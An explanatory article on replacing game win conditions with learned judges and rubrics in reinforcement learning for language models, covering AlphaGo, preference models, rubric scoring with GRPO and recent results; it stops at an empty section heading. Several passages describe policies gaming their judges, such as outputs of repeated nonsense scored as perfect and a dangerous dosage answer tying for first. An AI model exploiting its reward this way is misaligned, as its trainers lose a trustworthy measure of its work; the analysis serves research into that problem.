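# Whether learned judges and rubrics can replace a game's win condition in reinforcement learning

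## What does a win condition supply, and which tasks lack one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and scoring. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The program being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and chess better than any person. AI companies use the same family of algorithms in a late stage of training language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT.

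In a board game, the reward comes from the rules, which determine who has won when the game ends. A win condition is a rule that settles this exactly and automatically. Medical advice, strategy memos and short stories have no such rule, so developers often have a second model read the answer and grade it. Any learned model that grades in this way is a judge (some papers say "verifier"). Developers may also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria for the specific prompt. The rules did several different things for Go, and whether judges and rubrics can do the same for medicine or research depends on what those things were.

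### How AlphaGo learned from finished games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe AlphaGo, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. They started with imitation, training a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. Then came reinforcement learning. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero at every move until the game ended, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After that the algorithm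 went back over each move the policy had made and changed the network's weights, ρ, like this:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to move a in position s, and z is the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The derivative is the direction in weight space that makes the move more probable, so multiplying it by −1 makes the move less probable. Every move in a won game gets the same +1, even the blunders. The method still works because, over many games, good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do.

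The retrained policy beat the one trained only by imitation in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### AlphaGo used a learned judge as well

Go has a real reward, but AlphaGo also relied on a neural network's judgment, as essay grading does. To choose a move in a real game, the program looked ahead. It could not look all the way to the end, so it had to estimate who was winning in the positions it reached. A second network, the value network, supplied that estimate. It is a judge in the sense above, except that it grades board positions instead of answers.

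Silver and colleagues trained the first version of this judge on complete human games, and it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it had not. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the data contained far less information than the number of positions suggested. The researchers then had the policy play itself and trained the judge on 30 million positions, each from a separate game. This time the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. They had found the fault by comparing the judge's estimates with the results of finished games, and they fixed it with millions of new results, none of which required human judgement.

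During play, AlphaGo also averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. The version that used both won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one.

The successor program leaned on its judge much harder. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, present AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play in 2017 and used no human games. One network produces both the move probabilities p and the estimate v of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play. It evaluates the new positions with v, averages what it finds, and ends with a set of improved move probabilities, π. Training then reduces this quantity:

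l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result z. The second pulls the policy's raw move probabilities towards the search probabilities π, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Since z appears only in the first term, AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from the search and never directly from winning or losing. The search relies on the judge's estimates, except when a simulated line reaches the end of the game and is scored by the rules.

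A policy can therefore train on a judge's opinion and become superhuman, provided something keeps correcting the judge. Suppose the judge v overrates a certain kind of position. The search will steer games into such positions, and the program will lose those games. Because the algorithm draws its training data from the latest 500,000 games, the policy's exploitation of the error will add positions labeled −1 to the data, and training on them will correct v.

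To save computing, DeepMind's program resigned games that its own evaluation rated as hopeless. This was the one place where an estimate could replace a game's actual result, so the researchers turned resignation off in 10% of games and played them to the end. That let them keep the share of wrongly abandoned games below 5%. A judge's score for an essay can't be checked this way, because an essay has no equivalent of playing to the end. Game programs and language-model training both use a judge, so the argument over language models is about what corrects the judge.

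### What the rules of a game provide

A win condition most obviously supplies an exact verdict, though even in Go this took some care. Human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries between territories. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal alternative that a program can apply to any final position, but played its evaluation matches under Chinese rules.

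Scoring a finished game also takes almost no computation or human effort. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and no person had to look at any of them. Generating the games takes much more computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which extended the method to other games as AlphaZero, used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games.

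More importantly, a win condition's verdict stays valid however hard the policy optimises against it. Winning is the whole aim, so even an ugly or baffling sequence of moves succeeds if it wins. Because the score and the goal are the same, training cannot separate them, and developers can continue for as long as they can pay for the computing. DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and 29 million games. This version then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

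A game's result also encodes no human expertise. Training a policy to imitate experts does little to push it far beyond them. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, with a network of the same design trained to predict expert moves. The imitation network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero also came to favor corner sequences that professionals had not known. The network that agreed more with experts was the weaker player, which is a difficulty for any scheme that rewards agreement with experts.

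Finally, self-play provides an opponent that is always about as good as the policy. This matters because a player learns little from opponents it always beats or always loses to. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game trial. AlphaZero dropped the trial and always played against its latest version. This benefit comes from the game having two sides, and an exact verdict alone does not provide it. A mathematics problem can have an exact verdict too, but its difficulty is fixed, so a policy that always solves it has nothing left to learn from it.

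### Tasks with a checker and tasks without

Some language model tasks are close to games in the first three respects. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on training language models, gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and tests whether the tenth value is 55. A program that determines whether an answer is right without relying on a model's judgment is called a checker, and a task is verifiable if a checker for it exists.

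Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Scoring the explanation means weighing its clarity, accuracy and completeness, and no definitive answer exists to compare it with. A summary has no definitive answer either. A program can count its words and perhaps confirm that every name in it occurs in the original, but it cannot determine whether the summary kept the important points. A laboratory test may settle whether a doctor's diagnosis was right, but not whether the patient understood the doctor's explanation and heard what they needed to decide about treatment. A research plan is even harder to score, because carrying it out might take a year and good plans sometimes fail through bad luck.

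These tasks are called unverifiable because no program can judge the work millions of times without error. Experienced editors and doctors can often tell good work from bad, and may largely agree.

Lambert remarks that the clean split between tasks with and without a checker is useful for teaching but rare in real training, where developers mix checkers, rubrics and other rewards. A checker usually covers only part of what a person wants. Code can pass every test and be impossible to maintain, and a faulty derivation can end in a correct answer. Even in mathematics, developers have to choose problems of suitable difficulty, whereas self-play in Go automatically provided an opponent of similar strength. Lambert lists several teams that sample a model's answers before training and keep the problems it solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time, because it learns nothing from problems it always or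 never solves.

### Karpathy's objection

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, made the best-known case against learned judges in *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024). He criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that had made ChatGPT an agreeable assistant. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, developers train a judge, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and the judge's score becomes the reward. Karpathy asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo this way.

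To train a Go player from human preferences, researchers would show people pairs of positions and ask which they like better. They would collect perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, train a network to imitate the preferences, and then train the policy to choose moves that lead to positions the network scores highly. Karpathy calls the network's score a "vibe check" and expects the project to produce nothing interesting, for two reasons.

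The first problem is that the preferences may be wrong. People would be rating how a position looks to them, which is a proxy for whether it wins, and a model that imitated their ratings perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's comparison with the network trained on expert moves gives this some support, although it concerned imitation of moves and not reinforcement learning on preferences. Karpathy's version is a thought experiment, and he doesn't report testing it.

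He considers the second reason much worse. The preference model is a large network that has seen a limited sample of positions. Its scores outside that sample are arbitrary, and some bad positions will get very high scores by accident. Training a policy to raise the score pushes it toward those positions. In language models, Karpathy says, this can produce an assistant that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the" while the preference model rates the answers as excellent. Developers can add the offending answers to the judge's training data, but further training then leads the policy to others. So they stop training the policy after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

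The argument holds even though AlphaGo also had a learned judge. Its value network was a large network with limited experience, and it presumably had the same kind of blind spots. In Go, these could be corrected because finished games labelled each new one correctly and automatically, as fast as the policy could find it. In RLHF, the corrections have to come from more human opinions, which are slow to collect and, unlike game results, can be wrong. A defender of learned judges has to say what will correct the judge's errors in place of finished games.

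Karpathy still sees a use for RLHF because, for many tasks, choosing the best of several candidates is much easier than writing a good one from scratch. Most people would struggle to write a decent poem about paperclips but could pick the best of five. Training on their choices can therefore take a model beyond what they could have written, so a judge's skill at the task need not be the policy's limit. Karpathy calls Go's reward "impossible to game" and lists tasks for which he saw no objective reward in 2024, including translating Java code into Python. But developers can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so at least that task looks easier to check than he allowed.

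Karpathy had written earlier that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. That changed quickly for tasks whose results can be checked automatically. In his review of 2025, excerpted in Willison (2025), Karpathy describes training on automatically verifiable rewards as the new major stage of language model development, and says that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles developed strategies that look like reasoning. A month before that review, in a passage Willison also reproduces, he called verifiability the feature that best predicts what a neural network can learn to do well. The task has to allow many fresh attempts, with a reward for each.

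Karpathy is enthusiastic about checkers, but in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called reinforcement learning terrible, though better than the imitation that came before it. A model may work through a long solution and get back one number, which the algorithm applies to every step, including the wrong ones. AlphaGo's training adjusted its moves in the same crude way. He granted that a model with a correct answer to aim for can find solutions no human would have thought of.

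He had, if anything, become more skeptical of model judges. He recalled a training run in which the reward suddenly became perfect, as though the model had solved mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks. He said that training against such judges might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He was recalling these figures in conversation, and they are hard to reconcile with the few hundred or thousand steps he had allowed preference models a year earlier, so the number of steps before training fails probably varies a great deal between set-ups. He also thought that repeatedly patching the judges would probably make their flaws harder to find, though he was not sure, and noted that the leading laboratories publish little about what they have tried.

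By 2026 Karpathy's position was less absolute than the AlphaGo comparison suggests. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he expects that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

### Two meanings of "replace"

Replacing a win condition with a judge or rubric could mean that the reward keeps tracking quality as training goes on, so a policy that scores higher after ten thousand steps than after one thousand also gives better answers. The "dhdhdhdh" run failed in this sense. Testing for this requires a measure of quality that was not used in training, such as a stronger judge or a panel of experts.

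Replacing a win condition could also mean training a model to become more skilled than the judge and the people who wrote the rubric, as AlphaGo Zero became better than every Go player whose games it might have copied. This is the more ambitious claim, and testing it requires comparing the model with the experts themselves.

Go's win condition provided both a reward that can't be fooled and a way to surpass human players, so the two are easy to confuse. A judge that nobody can fool might still improve a policy only until the judge can't tell good work from better, which could be enough for a company that wants a dependable assistant. Conversely, because judging poems is easier than writing them, a short training run with a fallible judge might make a policy a better poet than its human raters before the reward stops tracking quality.

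## How is a judge's opinion turned into a reward?

When a task's answers can't be verified, the reward for each answer has to come from an opinion. Developers get the reward from a preference model trained on people's choices, a language model asked to grade the answer, or a language model that scores the answer against a rubric. All three methods discard part of the opinion when they reduce it to a number, and the policy learns only from that number.

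### Preference models

To turn thousands of raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength p and assumed that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, turns this into:

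P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The scores come from a neural network. In the standard construction that the RLHF Book describes, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r. They then train it on pairs by reducing this loss:

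loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the network already scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the rejected answer, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the pairs it gets wrong change it most.

Raters can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the network overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, so they averaged all the pairs from one prompt into a single update.

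Turning choices into scores loses information. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the data can't determine whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than a good answer to another. The loss also treats slight and strong preferences the same. Meta tried to correct this in Llama 2 by requiring a larger score gap where raters had a stronger preference, but dropped the idea in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert notes that preferences over complex answers can form such cycles, and that they drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

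### Asking a language model for a verdict

Developers can also skip the training and ask an existing language model to judge. In the simplest version, called pointwise, the judge grades one answer at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical pointwise set-up as a baseline. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. In a variant, the judge also reads a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. It can then check the answer against the reference, so it needs less knowledge of its own.

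A ten-point scale produces many ties, especially near the top, where many decent answers get full marks and the policy can't learn which was better. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LLM-as-a-Coach* that such a rating carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The judge may also have written a paragraph about what was wrong with the answer, but ordinary reinforcement learning discards it.

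One remedy is G-Eval, which *RubriX* (2026) summarises. It averages the ratings a language model might write, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. A judge that gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 thus produces 7.4. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), finer ratings often improved training but did not consistently make the judge more accurate.

In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers and picks one. The RLHF Book reproduces a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, which suggests that these can sway the verdict. The instruction does not remove the judge's preference for a position on its own, so careful users run every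 pair twice with the answers swapped. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing a trained model with its starting point, and averages the results.

The MT-Bench prompt puts the explanation before the verdict because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. However, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found no order that was better on every measure.

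A pairwise verdict has to be converted into a reward, because "A is better" doesn't assign a number to either answer. A developer can score each answer by how often it wins against others, or use the verdicts to train a preference model.

### Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic took the second route in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the work that rubric rewards grew out of. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without having people label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles in plain English. For each comparison, a language model read a conversation, two possible replies and one principle drawn at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

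The question was multiple choice, so the researchers could use the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as the label, which preserved the model's uncertainty. They then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used its score as the reward. The preference model was more robust when the machine-labelled comparisons drew on all 16 principles than when they all used the same one.

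Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing a reply. In their tests, this helped larger models pick the better one. But the judge usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. They got better behavior by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which preserved the judge's choice but removed nearly all the confidence attached to it.

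The same 16 principles applied to every prompt. This works well for harmlessness, because "less harmful" means roughly the same thing in most conversations. It works less well for medicine or science, because no general principle specifies what a good answer about a child's fever should contain.

### Rubrics and their arithmetic

Mahmoud and colleagues give each criterion in a rubric a positive weight if it describes something the answer should do and a negative weight if it describes something to avoid. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the program computes:

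R = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checker is a special case of a rubric. It has a single criterion, "the answer is correct", and a program rather than a model marks it.

Suppose a parent asks how to care for a child with a fever at home. The rubric gives 5 points for listing the symptoms that call for urgent care, 3 for advising regular fluids and 2 for explaining what usually causes a fever, and subtracts 2 for stating a medicine dosage without support. The absolute values of the weights sum to 12. The policy writes four answers, and the judge applies the rubric correctly to each.

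| Answer | Desired criteria met | Unsupported dosage? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | urgent symptoms, fluids | no | (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 10/12 | +0.94 |
| B | all three | yes | (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 10/12 | +0.94 |
| C | fluids | no | (3 + 2)/12 = 5/12 | −1.41 |
| D | urgent symptoms | no | (5 + 2)/12 = 7/12 | −0.47 |

The last column comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training algorithm that both Gunjal's and Mahmoud's teams used. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how an answer did against the other answers to the same prompt:

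advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 8/12, and the standard deviation is about 2.12/12 when calculated by dividing by the number of answers, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. The advantage then raises or lowers the probability of each answer, as the game result z did for each move in AlphaGo. Two restraints keep the changes small. Once an answer's probability has moved by a set fraction in the rewarded direction, moving it further adds nothing to the objective. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model.

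*Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO is attractive because it avoids training a critic, the second network that the older algorithm PPO uses to predict how well the policy will do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. Subtracting this average also suits preference models, because it removes any arbitrary constant the model adds to its scores for a given prompt.

The division can also exaggerate small differences between rewards. If a group has two answers with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards were 0.90 and 0.10. A judge's small random errors can therefore produce as strong a training signal as a large difference in quality. When every answer gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero, so a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

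### The dangerous answer ties for first place

Training reinforces answer B as strongly as answer A, although B gives a parent an unsupported dosage for a child. The judge made no mistake, but the 2 points B earned for explaining what causes fevers offset the 2 points it lost on the dosage.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general property of weighted sums, which let a policy make up for a critical failure by collecting easier points. Its own version of the standard formula subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the total of the positive weights alone and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Under that formula, A and B both get 0.8, C gets 0.3 and D gets 0.5. The advantages are the same as before because, apart from the clipping, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which GRPO removes. The advantages would differ only if an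 answer's score fell below 0 and was clipped.

Raising the penalty for the dosage error from −2 to −5 would discourage B only slightly, because B would tie with D and have an advantage of about −0.14. Another option is to stop points earned on other criteria from offsetting a violation. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed violation cancels the credit earned on the positive criteria. In the fever example, that rule would cut B's reward to zero and lower its advantage to about −1.37. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer fails any criterion marked essential. Both rules rely more heavily on the judge, because a single wrong mark can eliminate the whole reward.

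Adding up points also ignores connections between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that the usual sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist. An answer might then earn points for explaining how to use a treatment even though it recommended the wrong one.

Gunjal and colleagues tested another way to combine the criteria, called implicit aggregation. The judge receives the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled by importance, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights, and a judge that treats a wrong dose as dangerous could give B a 2. This version did best in their tests, but developers can't tell how much the judge counted each criterion. With explicit weights, a developer who finds answers like B among the top scorers can see why and change the rubric.

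### Where the criteria and weights come from

Experts can write rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing models. Gunjal and colleagues found few collections with expert-written rubrics, so they had strong language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, the model received a reference answer as a substitute for an expert and wrote 7 to 20 criteria.

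Each criterion in a rubric should be self-contained, so that a judge can mark it without knowing the subject. "States the correct maximum dose" fails because the judge would have to know the dose. "States that adults should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" works because the judge only has to check whether the answer says so. A good rubric thus relies on the expertise of whoever wrote the criteria, which lets a cheap model judge answers on subjects it doesn't know. It also means that an error in the reference answer can carry over into the rubric and then the reward.

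The writing model also sorted the criteria into categories, and the researchers set each category's weight by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls as things to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"), so their weighted average works the same way as Mahmoud and colleagues' formula. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that other teams learn the weights from preference data or adjust them during training. It also shows that criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally. If a judge gives graded marks, a criterion with a wide gap between the marks for good and bad answers affects the reward more than one with a narrow gap.

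A model can write the rubric during training. In *RubricEM* (2026), the judge writes criteria for each question after the policy has made eight attempts at it, then scores each attempt. A batch of 32 questions takes 32 calls to write the rubrics and 256 to score the attempts.

### What a judgment costs

In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt each time, so the judge had about a million answers to grade.

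A preference model needs the least compute per answer, because it reads the text once and writes nothing. A language-model judge has to read the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and then write its verdict. Writing an explanation first makes it slower, and longer rubrics add more compute. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's fixed principles had an advantage here, because a server can process a repeated text once and reuse the work, while a new rubric for each prompt requires fresh processing.

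Mahmoud and colleagues saved calls by having the judge mark every criterion in one reply. A program then added up the marks. Their rubrics averaged about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts, so a separate call for each criterion would have required some 26 million calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the two approaches on three language models. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, partly because each whole-rubric request was longer.

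The evidence is mixed on whether judging all the criteria at once makes the verdicts worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports that grouping judgments generally weakened both their quality and the training that relied on them. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that marking medical criteria one at a time changed the judges' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. A developer can also judge only some of the criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that selects half of them, which cut requests by 49%.

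Pairwise judging takes more compute because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Grading 16 answers individually takes 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, and the judge reads two answers in each call. Comparing all 16 with one fixed answer, again in both orders, takes 32 calls, but then the judge never compares the policy's answers with each other. Training a preference model on a stock of pairwise verdicts, as Anthropic did, requires making the comparisons only once, but the stock contains answers from before the training, and the policy's later answers may look quite different.

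Small judges can use far less computing than large ones. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a probe, a small classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts. The probe learned from 500 answers that GPT-4o had marked, at a cost of about $2.43. By the point of comparison, the larger judge had used 25 hours of computing and the probe 2.3, and the policy trained with the probe scored slightly higher on science questions. That was a single matched comparison, so it doesn't show that small judges are generally as good. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their more accurate judge was substantially more expensive to run than the weaker one, and that this is partly why developers still train with weak judges.

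## What has training on judges and rubrics improved so far?

Training with judges and rubrics has raised models' scores on medical questions, science, instruction-following, creative writing and research planning. Five studies report enough detail to compare. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained models to answer medical and science questions. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used questions drawn from US government technical documents. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained models to follow detailed instructions. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a model called Rubicon to write better in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), at Meta, trained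 a model to plan research in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*.

A score can rise because the answers improved or because the policy learned what its judge rewards, so the table also lists who graded the final answers.

| Study | Policy | Judge in training | Prompts | Main result | Final grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | about 20,000 per subject | up to 31% (HealthBench) and 7% (GPQA-Diamond) above plain ratings, in relative terms | HealthBench: the training judge, with physicians' rubrics. GPQA: answer match |
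| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, plus programs | 130,000 | gains over the starting model on all five benchmarks | programs on IFEval, mostly language models elsewhere |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | language-model critics | about 5,000 | average over seven benchmarks 65.3 → 70.5 | each benchmark's own scoring |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-OSS-20B | about 70,000 | rubric score 26.1% → 71.7% | the training judge |
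| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | a frozen copy of the policy | 6,872 (machine learning) | preferred over the starting model in 70% of comparisons | 25 human experts |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All five policies have 7 to 30 billion parameters, which is small enough for outside researchers to train.

### Rubrics against plain ratings

At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Gunjal and colleagues reported an experiment that kept the policy, the judge and the training algorithm the same and changed what the judge received. Their best policy trained with implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a single rating based on the whole rubric. They reported that it beat a policy trained on plain ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These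 gains are relative, so a 31% gain raises a score of 30 to about 39.

Much of the improvement in medicine may come from giving the judge expert knowledge in any form. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer, but no rubric, raised the score to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, and physicians' rubrics raised it to 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers reached only 32.0%. The paper calls this last result significantly better than using a reference answer alone, but the difference is 0.3 points.

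Having a rubric for each prompt mattered more than how its criteria were weighted. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse. Keeping only the essential criteria in each rubric cut the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels from the criteria raised it to 38.8%. Removing the criteria that described mistakes to avoid made no difference, perhaps because the models that wrote the rubrics were bad at predicting the policy's mistakes. Training on rubrics that the same model wrote from reference answers gave scores of 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so gaps of a point or two are probably noise.

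Hand-set weights may matter little because they don't reflect how well each criterion separates the policy's current answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces them with a statistical model from exam design. A network predicts from each criterion's text how difficult it is and how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The model then estimates an answer's overall quality from its pattern of marks.

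Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical argument for splitting a judgment into criteria at all. Suppose the judge's mark on each criterion contains a random error with variance τ², and the errors are independent. The error in the weighted average then has variance:

τ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

The fever rubric had weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, ignoring signs, so its score has a variance of (42/144)τ², or about 0.29τ². A single overall rating with the same error would have a variance of τ², more than three times as much. The argument fails for errors that recur across criteria, such as a tendency to overrate confident prose, because they don't average out. A judge that marks a whole rubric in one reply probably makes some such errors.

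### Checklists against preference models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists directly with preference models. A language model wrote a checklist for each instruction after looking at several weak and strong attempts at it. The researchers then sampled two answers from the policy, and a judge scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. They averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When a program could check an item, such as whether the answer contained a given word, they averaged in its result too. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

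They repeated the training with the same judge but no checklist, and with Skywork, a highly ranked preference model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |
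| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |

The first three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general assistance. Only the checklist improved all five scores. The paper's title still overstates the result, because Skywork did better on both general assistance benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

A checklist helped the judge in one of their examples, where an instruction asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist that covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the sentence accurately, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

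Skywork was also much better than the checklist method at predicting which answer people prefer, choosing correctly on 98.1% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs against 88.5%. Yet training with it lowered the policy's scores on two of the three instruction-following tests. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is in training. The policy also had little chance to find the judge's mistakes, since it generated all its answers before training began. Checklists may work less well when the judge grades new answers throughout training.

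Smaller projects have reported smaller gains. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria. Its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 other prompts, but the researchers also used those prompts to pick the best version of the model, which inflates the result. The model's answers became a third shorter, so it didn't meet more criteria just by writing more.

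Rubrics can also help where a checker exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used checkers for closed-form problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that combining them worked better than using either alone. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (October 2026) uses the rubric to find and train weak skills as well as to score answers. It reports gains of up to 7.43 points over the starting model on science questions.

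### Writing and research plans

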